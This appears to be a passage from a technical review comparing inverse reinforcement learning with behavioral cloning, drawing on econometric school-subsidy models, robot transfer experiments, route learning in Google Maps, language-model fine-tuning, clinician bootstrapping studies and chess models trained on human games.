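- For girls, the model predicted an increase of 10.1 percentage points, based on the treatment group's situation in 1997. Three ways of calculating the effect from the experiment gave between 7.9 and 10.3 points.
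- For boys, the model predicted an effect about as large as for girls. The experiment showed smaller effects, most of which were not statistically significant.

The model matched boys' attendance with the subsidy but overstated the subsidy's effect on them, because it tended to predict slightly too little attendance without it. Its predictions were worst for children who were behind in school and had finished sixth grade. Predicted attendance there was 7.2 points too high for girls and 8.4 points too high for boys, although the experimental estimates are imprecise because the group is small.

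Todd and Wolpin also used the model to predict the effects of programs that nobody had tried. They estimated that the original subsidy, if available throughout a couple's marriage, would add 0.54 years to the average child's schooling. Paying larger amounts from sixth grade onward, at the same total cost, would increase this gain by about a quarter. Giving families 5,000 pesos a year with no conditions would achieve only about a fifth of the gain and cost far more. The experiment could not test these predictions, so their credibility comes from the model's performance on the original program.

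The assumption that a peso of subsidy has the same effect as a peso of a child's wages is also open to doubt. In *Education Choices in Mexico*, Attanasio, Meghir and Santiago (2010) estimated a different structural model of the same program, using data from villages with and without it. According to Todd and Wolpin, these data let them estimate separate effects of the two kinds of income on schooling. Todd and Wolpin could not do this because they had set aside the data on families who received the subsidy.

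Todd and Wolpin cite earlier comparisons in which structural models had mixed results. In 1992, Robin Lumsdaine, James Stock and David Wise used data from before 1982 to forecast how many of a firm's workers would leave when it offered a retirement bonus in 1982. Their structural model did better than a standard statistical one. In 1997, Michael Keane and Wolpin forecast the later occupations of young American men. Their structural model predicted white-collar employment better than a statistical model did, but blue-collar employment worse. No policy changed in that test, so it is more a test of extrapolation to older ages than of the Lucas critique.

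### Rewards for a robot with a different body

In robotics, the transition law often changes because the robot's body or surroundings differ from those in the demonstrations. Adversarial IRL (AIRL), whose score has a reward part and a shaping part, is designed to learn a reward that carries over to the new conditions.

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, train a classifier and a decision rule in turn. The classifier sees a transition and estimates the probability that it came from the expert as

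e^f / (e^f + π(a|s))

where f is the score and π is the current decision rule. The rule then trains on the classifier's log odds, f − log π(a|s), which amounts to maximizing the score plus an entropy bonus. If training succeeds completely, the rule matches the expert's and the classifier can only guess, so its estimate is always one half. Then e^f = π(a|s), and the score is log π(a|s). A score without any particular structure is therefore reward A, and Fu and colleagues call it "entangled" because it rewards each action for being the expert's choice in the original environment.

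Their remedy is to write the score as g(s) + βh(s′) − h(s). If the true reward depends only on the state and each action has a certain outcome, the soft Bellman equation gives

log π(a|s) = r(s) + βV(s′) − V(s)

This has the same form, so h can take the place of V and g the place of r. The match is unique up to a constant only if the states are also linked in the way described earlier. Otherwise, different parts of the environment could have different constants.

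Fu and colleagues then prove that a state-only reward that explains the expert in one such environment leads to the right decisions under every transition law. This holds because shaping a state-only reward normally makes it depend on the action, since different actions lead to states with different potentials. The reward stays state-only if all the states that can follow a given state have the same expected potential, and the links between states then force the potential to be constant.

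The guarantee can fail when outcomes are random. Kang points out that the score uses the next state that occurred, while log π depends on the average over possible next states. A later variant of AIRL uses an estimate of that average in the score, but Kang shows that this alone does not make the split between reward and shaping unique.

In a first test, Fu and colleagues generated small random problems with 16 states and 4 actions. AIRL with a state-only reward recovered the true reward, and planning with it was optimal when they changed the transition law. When the reward could also depend on the action, AIRL learned a shaped reward, and planning with it did only slightly better than random choice under the new law.

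A second test used a simulated four-legged robot called the "ant". Fu and colleagues learned rewards from demonstrations of a healthy ant running forward. They then shrank and disabled two of its front legs and trained a new decision rule on each learned reward. For comparison, they took a rule that GAIL, an adversarial method for copying behavior without recovering a reward, had learned on the healthy ant, and ran it unchanged in the disabled one. GAN-GCL is an earlier IRL method that classifies whole runs instead of single transitions. The scores are averages over five runs:

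| Method | Score with two legs disabled |
|---|---|
| Training on the true reward | 315.5 |
| Training on AIRL's state-only reward | 130.3 |
| Training on GAN-GCL's state-only reward | −43.4 |
| Training on GAN-GCL's state-action reward | −44.8 |
| Rule copied by GAIL | −58.8 |

The copied rule was nearly optimal on the healthy ant but could not move the disabled ant forward at all. With AIRL's reward, the disabled ant learned to turn to face the direction of travel and crawl with its hind legs, which no demonstration had shown.

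The comparison with GAIL is slightly uneven because the copied rule had no practice in the new body. A third test compared different forms of reward, with practice for all of them. Fu and colleagues trained a simulated point to reach a goal in a small maze, then moved the wall to block the demonstrated route. The point practised in the new maze with each of the learned rewards. Only AIRL's state-only reward consistently led it to the goal, while the rewards that depended on the action favoured the old route.

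Even a state-only reward does not always carry over well. AIRL's 130.3 is far below the 315.5 from the true reward. *oIRL* (2020) later tested AIRL on an ant that had to crawl sideways. AIRL scored 134.3 when one leg was shortened but −11.6 when all the legs were twice as long, and the paper's own method scored higher in both cases. One possible explanation for the poor transfer is that training rarely reaches the exact optimum that the theorem assumes.

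### Why welfare judgments need rewards

Even a perfect forecast of people's behavior is not enough to determine whether a change would make them better off. A decision rule gives the frequency of each action but does not specify which outcomes are better than others.

Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. Because the tax has varied little, past data are of little help in predicting what a cut would do. Rawat and Rust describe a 2022 study by Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues, who estimated the preferences of Danish households from the cars they owned and traded. Gillingham's team then used these preferences to calculate which cars people would own, and at what prices, under other taxes. They concluded that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher tax on fuel could make most Danes better off, raise more revenue and reduce carbon dioxide emissions. Unlike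 the forecast for Mexico, this one could not be checked against an experiment. Even with an experiment, it would be hard to test the claim that most people would be better off, because nobody observes welfare directly.

The subsidy of 1 has the same effect on the machine operator's welfare under rewards A, B and C. An operator who starts with a new machine gains a discounted total of 3.87 from the subsidy, which costs the government 4.33. The 0.46 difference is a loss because the subsidy pays for some replacements that the operator values at less than their full cost. Kalouptsidi and colleagues prove that adding known amounts to payoffs always has an identified effect on both welfare and behavior.

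Comparing two decision rules under the present transition law does not require the true reward either. Van der Laan and colleagues show that log π is enough, because shaping adds the same amount to the value of every rule that starts from the same state. For example, log π is enough to calculate that always keeping beats always replacing by 16.7.

We can identify how other changes affect behavior, but not how they affect welfare. Suppose every payoff doubles while the private shocks stay the same. All three rewards then predict that the operator will replace 1.6% of new machines and 58% of worn ones. But starting from a new machine, the operator loses 18.4 under reward B, where most payoffs are costs, and gains 1.4 under reward C, where the operator profits from replacing worn machines.

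If new machines stop wearing out, the rewards give different predictions for both. An operator who starts with a new machine gains 13.7 under reward B, gains nothing under reward A, and loses 4.6 under reward C because there will be no more worn machines to sell. To decide how much to pay for the improvement, an analyst would need evidence from outside the log on running costs or resale prices.

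## Which gives the better imitation from the same demonstrations?

Neither approach is always better when conditions stay the same and the only aim is to act like the expert. IRL tends to need fewer demonstrations when a simple reward explains complicated behavior and the learner knows the transition law or can practice in the environment. Behavioral cloning tends to need fewer when the decision rule itself is simple, or when the expert is consistent but luck strongly affects the outcomes. In many experiments where IRL does better, it has information about the environment that behavioral cloning lacks, so it is hard to tell how much of the advantage comes from learning a reward.

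### Is a reward shorter than a rule?

Ng and Russell argued that the reward function is the most succinct description of a task. *Learning from Demonstrations* (Piot, Geist and Pietquin, 2013) calls this the key idea behind inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). If a reward takes fewer numbers to describe than a decision rule, a learner should need fewer demonstrations to estimate the reward.

In the small machine example, the reward is no shorter than the rule, since the rule consists of two probabilities and reward B consists of two costs. But in the mazes that Morin and colleagues used, a copy had to learn the right move in every square, while the reward could be just a prize at the exit.

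The difference is largest when the goal changes from one demonstration to the next. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, Abueg and colleagues, 2023) makes this point about choosing routes. Suppose a town has 1,000 road segments with three possible turns at the end of each. A table with a reward for each turn has 3,000 entries, and so does a decision rule for a single destination. A rule for all 1,000 destinations has three million entries, but the same 3,000 rewards still suffice because only the destination changes.

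A reward gives a route only when combined with a map, though. The rule's three million entries include information that a planner would get from the road network, so the reward is shorter partly because it leaves out the transition law. A company that already has the map therefore has less to learn, but a robot that doesn't know how its body will respond to its motors has to learn this separately.

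### Learning routes from 110 million trips

Barnes and colleagues used this saving to learn the preferences of Google Maps users from 110 million trips. Rawat and Rust describe the study as the largest published application of IRL. The road network had about 200 million states, and the reward for each segment depended on features such as travel time, distance, road surface and speed limit. A suggested route counted as correct only if it matched the traveler's route exactly. These are the results for nine cities:

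| Basis of the suggested route | Reward parameters worldwide | Correct, driving | Correct, two-wheelers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest travel time | – | 40.3% | 45.1% |
| Travel time plus hand-tuned penalties | – | 42.7% | 44.8% |
| IRL with a linear reward | 3,900 | 45.5% | 49.4% |
| IRL with a neural network | 144,000 | 46.3% | 50.0% |
| IRL with a network and a separate term for each segment | 360 million | 50.3% | 55.6% |

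For driving worldwide, IRL raised the share of correct routes from 42.8% with hand-tuned penalties to 49.6%, a gain of about 7 percentage points. The study reports this as a 16% improvement. For mopeds and scooters in the nine cities, it reports a 24% improvement, or about 11 percentage points.

The table only partly supports the argument from brevity. For driving, a reward with 3,900 parameters gained 2.8 points over the hand-tuned penalties, but gaining another 4.8 points took 360 million parameters. Some of those parameters corrected mistakes in the map. For example, the map marked a road in Nottingham as private because of a gate that is never closed, and training gave that segment a large positive adjustment. This improves the suggested routes, but anyone who took the reward literally would wrongly conclude that drivers prefer that segment for its own sake.

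The study doesn't show whether IRL imitates travelers better than cloning does, because Barnes and colleagues compared IRL methods only with one another and with hand-designed costs. They ruled out a cloned rule because the program would have to evaluate it at every step of every route a user requested. With a reward, the program can calculate the cost of each segment once, store it and find routes with a fast graph search.

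The form of the reward also mattered more than the choice of IRL method. With the largest reward model, three of the four methods were within half a percentage point of each other on driving routes. The best was a hybrid that assumes travelers weigh all possible routes for the next ten steps and then follow the best one. It trained 70% faster than the standard maximum entropy method.

### A hundred random problems

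Piot and colleagues compared the two approaches directly. They began with error bounds. If a classifier picks the wrong action in a share ε of the states the expert visits, its expected loss of discounted reward is at most

2εR / (1 − β)²

where R is the largest possible reward in one period, ignoring its sign. The bound for an IRL method called SCIRL, which they had available for comparison, has a similar term. It also has a term for errors in predicting the expert's future, and it multiplies both by a constant that may be large. They concluded that, in theory, estimating a reward only adds errors.

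But these bounds are too loose to show which method imitates better. With β = 0.99, rewards between −1 and 1, and an error rate of 1%, the classifier's bound is 200. Every discounted total lies between −100 and 100, so no rule could lose more than 200. Also, one bound measures the loss with the expert's own reward, and the other with the inferred reward.

The experiments used 100 random decision problems with 50 to 100 states, 5 to 10 actions and 2 to 5 possible next states for each action. The expert followed the optimal rule, and the learners trained on a single run of 50 to 500 steps. The classifier did well when every combination of state and action had its own random reward. It did poorly, and inverse reinforcement learning did better, when only a few combinations had a nonzero reward or when the reward depended only on the state.

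Their explanation is that frequent, varied rewards make the distant future less important, so a learner can treat each decision separately. If only one state gives a reward, the right action depends on where it leads many steps later.

However, IRL had a large advantage. After inferring a reward, Piot and colleagues calculated the best rule for it using the complete transition law, while the classifier had only the recorded states and actions. The classifier also used a table with separate entries for each state, so its choice was arbitrary in any state that the run had not reached. If the inferred reward identifies the state the expert was heading for, a planner can calculate how to get there from any other state. The experiment therefore shows the value of having both a reward and a known environment, not the value of the reward alone.

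### Practice without a known transition law

Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced in 2016, trains a copy of the expert through practice in the environment, so it doesn't need a known transition law. Like adversarial IRL, it alternates between training a classifier and training the copy. The classifier learns to distinguish the copy's state-action pairs from the expert's, and the copy learns to produce pairs that look more like the expert's.

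The copy's reward for a pair is −log D, where D is the classifier's probability that the pair came from the copy. For example, suppose a copy of the machine operator replaces 35.7% of machines regardless of their condition. In 1,400 periods, the counts and rewards are as follows:

| Pair | Operator | Copy | D | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a new machine | 450 | 321 | 42% | 0.88 |
| Replace a new machine | 50 | 179 | 78% | 0.25 |
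| Keep a worn machine | 450 | 579 | 56% | 0.58 |
| Replace a worn machine | 450 | 321 | 42% | 0.88 |

The copy gets more reward for keeping new machines and replacing worn ones, so it becomes more like the operator. Once its counts match the operator's, D is 50% and the reward is 0.69 for every pair, so the final classifier contains no information about what the operator wants.

Matching pairs is a stricter aim than matching actions. Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show this for the KL divergence, which splits into two parts:

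KL between pairs = KL between visited states + average KL between the decision rules

Cloning with log loss minimizes only the second part. The first part penalizes a copy whose actions lead to the wrong states, and estimating it requires practice or a known transition law. If the copy matches the expert's rule exactly in every state the expert visits, both parts are zero. Matching states therefore helps only when the copy must make mistakes because it has too little data or too simple a model.

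In the machine example, the first part is only 0.002 and the second is 0.013 for a copy that replaces 20% of new machines and 50% of worn ones. The first part can be much larger in tasks where errors compound.

### How much of the gap comes from practice?

Ghasemipour, Gu and Zemel (2019), in *Understanding the Relation Between Maximum-Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Behaviour Cloning*, note that recent IRL methods can learn from very few demonstrations in settings where cloning often fails, but that comparing the algorithms directly does not explain why. To separate the possible causes, they developed a family of methods that includes adversarial IRL and has objectives that are easier to compare with cloning's.

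A more recent experiment suggests that much depends on how a method uses its practice. Li, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning*, gave each method 64 expert runs on three simulated walking and hopping tasks. GAIL, OPT-AIL and their own method, MB-AIL, all learn a reward by comparing the copy with the expert, and all practice in the simulator. MB-AIL also learns a model of the transition law and uses it for planning. The scores are averages over three training runs:

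| Task | Expert | Cloning | GAIL | OPT-AIL | MB-AIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,609 | 2,857 | 3,212 | 3,439 | 3,451 |
| Walker2d | 4,637 | 2,697 | 3,777 | 4,238 | 4,170 |
| Humanoid | 5,885 | 343 | 1,614 | 2,014 | 5,816 |

Every method that practiced did better than cloning. But on the humanoid task, GAIL reached only 27% of the expert's score, while MB-AIL reached 99%. Both learned a reward from the same demonstrations, so the difference must come from something else, most likely MB-AIL's learned model of the environment.

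Other results support the same conclusion, because they show improvements that did not require inferring a reward. In the driving study by Lu and colleagues, practice without the safety reward already reduced failures. Zhang and colleagues' clones became more reliable once the demonstrations showed how the expert recovers.

### How many demonstrations does each approach need?

Recent theory can separate the two advantages because it counts demonstrations and practice runs separately. Li and colleagues analyze MB-AIL, which repeats the following steps:

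1. Run the current rule and add the results to the practice data.
2. Choose a reward under which the expert does much better than the rules tried so far.
3. Find all the candidate transition laws that fit the practice data almost as well as the best one.
4. Choose the rule and the transition law, among these candidates, that together promise the highest reward.

The final copy picks one of the rules it has tried at random for each run.

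Suppose the total reward of a run lies between 0 and 1, and we want the copy to lose at most ε of it. Let |Π| be the number of candidate rules, |R| the number of candidate rewards and σ² the relevant variance of the expert's results. Ignoring constants and minor factors, the guarantees of Foster and colleagues for cloning and of Li and colleagues for MB-AIL require these numbers of demonstrations:

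| Method | Consistent expert | Expert who acts at random |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning | log\|Π\| / ε | σ² log\|Π\| / ε² |
| MB-AIL, actions have certain outcomes | log\|R\| / ε | σ² log\|R\| / ε² |
| MB-AIL, outcomes depend on chance | σ² log\|R\| / ε² | σ² log\|R\| / ε² |

For example, let log|Π| be 100 and log|R| be 10, so that the reward is much simpler than the rule. With ε = 0.01 and σ² = 0.25, the formulas give:

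| Method | Consistent expert | Expert who acts at random |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 10,000 | 250,000 |
| MB-AIL, actions have certain outcomes | 1,000 | 25,000 |
| MB-AIL, outcomes depend on chance | 25,000 | 25,000 |

The simpler reward reduces the number of demonstrations by a factor of ten in three of the four comparisons. But if the expert is consistent and outcomes depend on chance, cloning needs fewer demonstrations even though the rule is more complicated. Cloning only requires observing what the expert does in each state, which chance does not affect. MB-AIL compares the expert's average reward with the copy's, and chance outcomes in the recorded runs make the expert's average noisy. Its standard error after n runs is σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of the reward from a single run, so reducing the error to ε takes about σ²/ε² runs.

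MB-AIL also needs practice runs, and their number grows with the complexity of the transition law. These runs in effect replace some of the demonstrations. If there is only one candidate reward, log|R| is zero and the learner needs no demonstrations, because the problem is ordinary reinforcement learning. In general, though, practice cannot replace all the demonstrations. Li and colleagues construct problems in which the expert's results vary and every imitation method needs on the order of σ²/ε² demonstrations. The number of demonstrations in their guarantee for MB-AIL is still larger than this minimum by a factor of log|R|, so the comparison with cloning covers only what researchers can guarantee, not the best possible methods.

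### When the transition law is known

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour study min-max IRL with a known transition law and a reward that is a weighted sum of d features. They prove that the squared error in the weights shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of recorded runs. The KL divergence between the expert's runs and the copy's, in excess of what the best reward in the class achieves, shrinks at the same rate. Earlier bounds on this excess shrank as 1/√n, so doubling the data reduced them by only 29% instead of halving them. The expert need not visit every state, but the demonstrations and the transition law together must be enough to distinguish the weights.

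When outcomes are deterministic and the expert's behavior fits the reward class, IRL's error is of order d/n. Foster and colleagues obtain the same rate for cloning when the expert's rule is a softmax over weighted sums of d features, so the faster rate does not put IRL ahead. The comparison depends on whether the reward or the decision rule has the simpler description.

Suppose the machine's log records 100 levels of wear, and an operator plans ahead with a running cost proportional to wear and a fixed replacement cost. IRL would be the better choice for this operator because two numbers describe the reward, while the replacement probabilities that result from planning may follow a curve that is hard to write down. Cloning would be the better choice for an operator who uses a rule of thumb in which the log odds of replacement rise linearly with wear. Two numbers describe this rule, but perhaps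 no pair of costs would produce it.

IRL can also have an advantage if the reward that people use to judge the copy is among the candidate rewards. When rewards are weighted sums of features, two rules with the same expected feature totals earn the same reward. A copy could therefore replace different machines than the operator does and still cost the workshop the same, as long as it matched the operator's average wear and number of replacements.

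### Copying text

A language model writes by choosing one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) describes this as a decision process in which the state is the text so far, the action is the next token and the transition adds that token to the text. Supervised fine-tuning uses log loss to train a model to predict the tokens of example answers, so it is behavioral cloning.

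Both approaches start with a known, deterministic transition law, so min-max IRL is equivalent to minimizing log loss over the decision rules that the candidate rewards produce. If reward learning does better than fine-tuning, the reason must be a different class of candidates, an additional term in the loss, or a difference in training.

Practice may also help a language model less than it helps a robot. A robot that has drifted off course can steer back, but a language model normally can't delete a wrong token once it has written it. Wulfmeier and colleagues give this as the reason the model's own samples add little to task performance in their experiments.

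They trained T5 and PaLM2 models with a method based on IQLearn, an earlier IRL algorithm. The loss for each token is

−log π(a|s) + λ × [log π(a|s) + V(s) − βV(s′)]²

The expression in brackets is the reward implied by the model's probabilities and state values, calculated using the formula that leaves V undetermined. When λ = 0, the method is ordinary fine-tuning. Otherwise, the second term links each token to the value of the text that follows.

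A language model computes a score for every possible token and turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax. Adding the same number to all the scores leaves the probabilities unchanged, so log loss doesn't depend on their overall level. The new method uses this level to represent V, so it doesn't need a separate network for it.

T5 models with up to 3 billion parameters performed slightly better on summaries and grade-school math problems when trained by inverse reinforcement learning than by ordinary fine-tuning, and their answers were noticeably more varied. PaLM2 also improved on summaries, math and translation, although ordinary fine-tuning was competitive at lower levels of accuracy. The gains were larger for small data sets and long answers. The main experiments used only the recorded examples, so training on the model's own samples cannot explain these gains. Adding such samples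 increased variety considerably but barely improved performance.

Without sampling, training was modestly slower than ordinary fine-tuning, taking 1.36 seconds per update of the largest T5 model compared with 1.03. Generating a batch of new text took another 1.82 seconds. GAIL was less practical because it worked on T5 only when training began from an already fine-tuned model, and it was very hard to stabilize on PaLM2.

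### Reading a reward from a model's probabilities

Since log π is a reward function that explains the decision rule π, any trained language model already contains a reward in this formal sense. *Around Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Score-based Classification* makes a related observation about classifiers, many of which learn a score for every state-action pair. It is less clear whether such a reward distinguishes good work from bad.

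Wulfmeier and colleagues tested this by calculating the total reward of answers that the models had written and correlating it with standard measures of quality. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the reward put the answers in exactly the same order as the measure:

| Task and measure | Reward from IRL | Reward from ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, word overlap with a reference | 0.64 | −0.05 |
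| Translation, phrase overlap with a reference | 0.43 | −0.05 |
| Math, correct answer with a calculator | 0.17 | −0.02 |

The rewards from ordinary fine-tuning were almost useless for ranking answers. One likely reason is that fine-tuning leaves the overall level of the scores undetermined, so rewards calculated from them contain arbitrary state values. The IRL models in this test had also trained on some of their own answers, which gave them weaker examples to contrast with the demonstrations. The correlation for math was probably low because only the final number counts, while the reward covers every token.

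A model's probabilities can still be a useful reward if they are for an answer known to be good. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a method in which the model writes out its reasoning and receives a reward equal to the log-probability it then gives to a reference answer.

If better reasoning raises the probability of the reference answer from one in a million to one in ten thousand, a reward equal to that probability rises by only about 0.0001, which gives the model almost nothing to learn from. A reward equal to the probability's natural logarithm rises by 4.6. With either reward, the information about quality comes from the reference answer, which is itself a demonstration.

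### When judging is easier than writing

In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) ask why learning a reward first should ever help. They mainly study training on preferences, using people's comparisons of pairs of answers. One approach adjusts the language model directly to fit the comparisons, while the other fits a reward to them and then trains the model on that reward with reinforcement learning. The second approach can't add information about people's preferences, because the reward comes from the same comparisons and the model's own samples contain no new judgments.

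They prove that the two approaches give the same result under ideal conditions if each candidate reward is the log-probability that one of the candidate models assigns to an answer. Training on the best-fitting reward then recovers the best-fitting model, as with cloning and IRL.

They also prove a related result for demonstrations. One method called SPIN trains a model to prefer the demonstrations to its own samples. In a linear version, the samples add a term to the gradient whose average is

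Σ p ∇log p = ∇ Σ p = 0

where p is the model's probability of an answer and the sum runs over all possible answers. The result is zero because the probabilities always add up to one. On average, this version therefore makes the same updates as ordinary fine-tuning.

In practice, though, learning a reward first and then training against it often works better. To find out why, Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia language models to summarize text. They used the same optimizer for both approaches, and trained the reward model and the direct method on the same data from the same starting model. They found evidence against several explanations, including better protection against drifting from the original model and a computational benefit from sampling. The best-supported explanation was that judging an answer is often simpler than producing one, as checking a route through a maze is easier than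 finding it.

Suppose there are a million candidate models but only ten simple ways of judging answers. Each way of judging has its own best model, so learning a reward first leaves ten models to choose from. This reduces the data needed by a factor of six in bounds that grow with the logarithm of the number of candidates. Ng and Russell made the same argument in a different setting, but here reward models are usually neural networks as large as the language model. The explanation therefore holds only if training finds a simple reward, even though the network could represent a complicated one. It gives no reason to expect an advantage on tasks where judging is as hard as writing.

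### A reward with eight features

*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) restricts the reward explicitly. Its method, PARED, describes each answer by eight numbers: ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness from another language model, the shares of several topics, and the length. A simple classifier uses these numbers, their squares and their products to learn to distinguish demonstrations from the answers of the model being trained. The reward is the logarithm of the classifier's probability that an answer is a demonstration, and PARED retrains the classifier as the model improves.

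GPT-5.1 wrote the demonstrations, half for adults and half for children, and the learner was a model with 3 billion parameters. A third language model compared its answers with those of the same model before training. The table shows how often the trained model won, leaving out ties:

| Training | 4,000 demonstrations | 500 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 79.0% | 57.9% |
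| PARED reward alone | 72.1% | 64.6% |
| Fine-tuning, then the PARED reward | 85.8% | 65.5% |

Fine-tuning did better than the reward alone with 4,000 demonstrations and worse with 500, as one would expect if a reward with few features takes less data to learn. With the larger set, using both clearly worked best. Fine-tuning can pick up details of the demonstrations that the reward's eight features miss, and the reward can then improve whole answers instead of single tokens.

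But the ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness bring in knowledge that the demonstrations don't contain. Training on a plain average of the two ratings, with no demonstrations, won 72.4% of comparisons, about the same as the PARED reward alone. Using demonstrations to infer the reward helped only after fine-tuning, where PARED won 85.8% and the plain average won 73.8%. The advantage with 500 demonstrations may therefore come more from the model that supplied the ratings than from the inferred reward. The win rate also measures the judge's preference rather than how closely an answer resembles what GPT-5.1 would have written.

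## What happens when the expert makes mistakes?

A copy of an expert's decision rule repeats the expert's systematic mistakes but can leave out random ones, so it sometimes does better than the expert. An analyst who infers a reward will interpret a systematic mistake as a preference unless their model of the expert's behavior allows for that mistake. The analyst can't distinguish mistakes from preferences using behavior alone, but can with other evidence, such as the outcomes of the decisions or someone's judgment of which attempts were better. A reward based on such evidence can lead to better decisions than any the expert made.

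### Managers and their own average

In *Consistency and Optimality in Managerial Decision Making*, Bowman (1963) proposed that a company could improve its managers' decisions by fitting rules to their past decisions instead of deriving the rules from a cost model. In *Extensions of Bowman's Theory on Managerial Decision-Making*, Kunreuther (1969) summarizes Bowman's theory as the claim that a manager makes good decisions on average but may vary a lot around that average.

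Suppose the best production level is 100 units, and the cost in dollars is the square of the deviation from it. A manager who averages 105 units with a standard deviation of 10 has an expected cost of 5² + 10² = $125. A rule that always chooses the manager's average costs $25. If the manager instead averages 115 with a standard deviation of 5, the rule only reduces the cost from $250 to $225. Copying the average therefore helps most when the manager's errors are mainly random. The average must also be a sensible action. If half the drivers pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, for example, a rule that copies their average steers straight at it.

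The review *Judgmental Bootstrapping* (Armstrong, 2001) reports that Bowman fitted regressions to production and workforce decisions at four companies, which made ice cream, chocolate, candy and paint. The fitted rules would have improved on the actual decisions at three of them. At an electronics firm, Kunreuther's two-variable rule would have allowed a 25% smaller inventory and better service. These results are hypothetical, since no company in these comparisons used its rule. Herbert Moskowitz gave 86 managers a simulated production problem in 1974, and none did better than the model of their own decisions.

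### Clinicians and their formulas

Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, tested the same idea on medical judgments. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had rated how likely each of 861 patients was to be psychotic rather than neurotic, using 11 scores from a personality test. For each clinician, Goldberg fitted a linear formula that predicted the clinician's ratings from the scores, without using the patients' diagnoses. He then compared the ratings and the formulas with the diagnoses:

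| Basis of the prediction | Correlation with the diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Typical clinician | 0.28 |
| Formula fitted to a typical clinician | 0.31 |
| Average rating of all 29 clinicians | 0.35 |
| Most accurate clinician | 0.39 |
| Most accurate formula fitted to a clinician | 0.43 |
| Best linear formula fitted to the diagnoses | 0.46 |

The formula was more accurate than the clinician it was modeled on in 86% of cases. When Goldberg fitted the formulas to only a seventh of the patients and tested them on the rest, they were still more accurate 79% of the time.

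Goldberg also worked out when a formula should win. Let Rₑ be the correlation of the diagnosis with the best linear formula for it, and Rₛ the correlation of the clinician's ratings with the formula fitted to them. Let G be the correlation between the two formulas, and C the correlation between the parts of the diagnosis and the ratings that the formulas leave unexplained. The formula's advantage over the clinician is

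G × Rₑ × (1 − Rₛ) − C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

The first term is the benefit of consistency, and the second is the loss of any valid judgment that a linear formula can't express. With the average values in the study (G = 0.68, Rₑ = 0.46, Rₛ = 0.77 and C = 0.08), the benefit is about 0.07 and the loss about 0.05. The loss can also exceed the benefit. In one group of 181 patients, the typical clinician's correlation was 0.20 and the typical formula's was 0.13.

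Averaging the 29 clinicians' ratings worked better than replacing a typical clinician with a formula. A formula fitted to that average did slightly worse (0.33) than the average itself, because averaging had already canceled most of the random error and left the formula little to remove.

Later evidence suggests that the gain is small for real experts. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) combined 35 studies covering 52 tasks. The formulas outperformed the judges in 42 tasks, by an average of 0.07 in correlation. The average gain was 0.12 for novices and 0.03 for experts, and the confidence interval for experts included zero.

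The formulas' success may come mostly from the experts' choice of variables and the direction of each effect, rather than from their particular weights. Dawes (1972) reported in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* that even random linear models were superior to real judges. Armstrong cites a reanalysis of four data sets in which weighting every variable equally did better than copying the experts' weights.

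Supervised learning does not remove a mistake that the expert makes consistently. Armstrong describes a 1917 study in which experts rated 500 ears of corn to predict the crop. A formula reproduced their ratings closely but had little correlation with the yield, because the experts gave too much weight to the length of the ear.

A more recent case is harder to interpret. Interviewers rated the chances of success of 26,197 conscripts to the Israeli military, and formulas fitted to their ratings predicted disciplinary problems slightly worse than the ratings themselves did (0.216 against 0.230). The interviewers favored independent conscripts, although we should not expect independence to prevent disciplinary problems. Armstrong calls this a wrong rule applied consistently. But the interviewers were rating success, so they may have valued independence for good reasons that the disciplinary record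 does not measure. We cannot tell from the ratings alone which explanation is right.

### Chess models that outplay their teachers

With a finite list of actions, the counterpart of a manager's average is the expert's most common choice. Suppose two experts face problems with five possible answers. Each expert is always right on a different half of the problems and guesses on the rest, so each is right 60% of the time. A perfect copy of their combined decision rule gives the right answer a probability of 60% on every problem and each wrong answer 10%. A copy that samples from these probabilities is right 60% of the time, like the experts, but one that always picks the most likely answer is always right.

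Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Transcendence* that sampling from a perfect copy of several experts can never earn more than the best expert, because the copy's expected reward is the average of the experts' rewards. Choosing the most likely action can earn more, and so can sampling at a low *temperature*, which shifts probability toward the most likely actions. A common way to sample at temperature τ is to raise each probability to the power 1/τ and rescale. At a temperature of 0.1, probabilities of 60% and 40% become 98% and 2%.

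They tested this by training language models with 50 million parameters on the text of human chess games from the website Lichess. The models never saw a board or the rules. Each learned only from players rated below a limit, and then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish:

| Highest rating in the training games | Model's rating at a temperature near zero |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | About 1,500 |
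| 1,300 | About 1,500 |
| 1,500 | No significant improvement on 1,500 |

Lowering the weakest model's temperature from 1 to almost zero raised the share of its moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 23% to 30%. Its estimated chance of winning rose by only 2.15 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. This fits the explanation that weak players often play reasonably until they blunder, and that different players blunder in different ways.

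Choosing the likeliest move removes errors only if good moves are more common than any particular mistake in the positions that matter. If 60% of players make the same mistake, sampling avoids it 40% of the time, while choosing the likeliest move never does. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the third model failed to improve because stronger players' mistakes vary less. In common positions, the moves in its training games did vary less than those of weaker players, but with only three data sets, this is weak evidence for the cause. Zhang and colleagues also say that their results show only that errors can be removed, not that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert.

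### How a mistake becomes a cost

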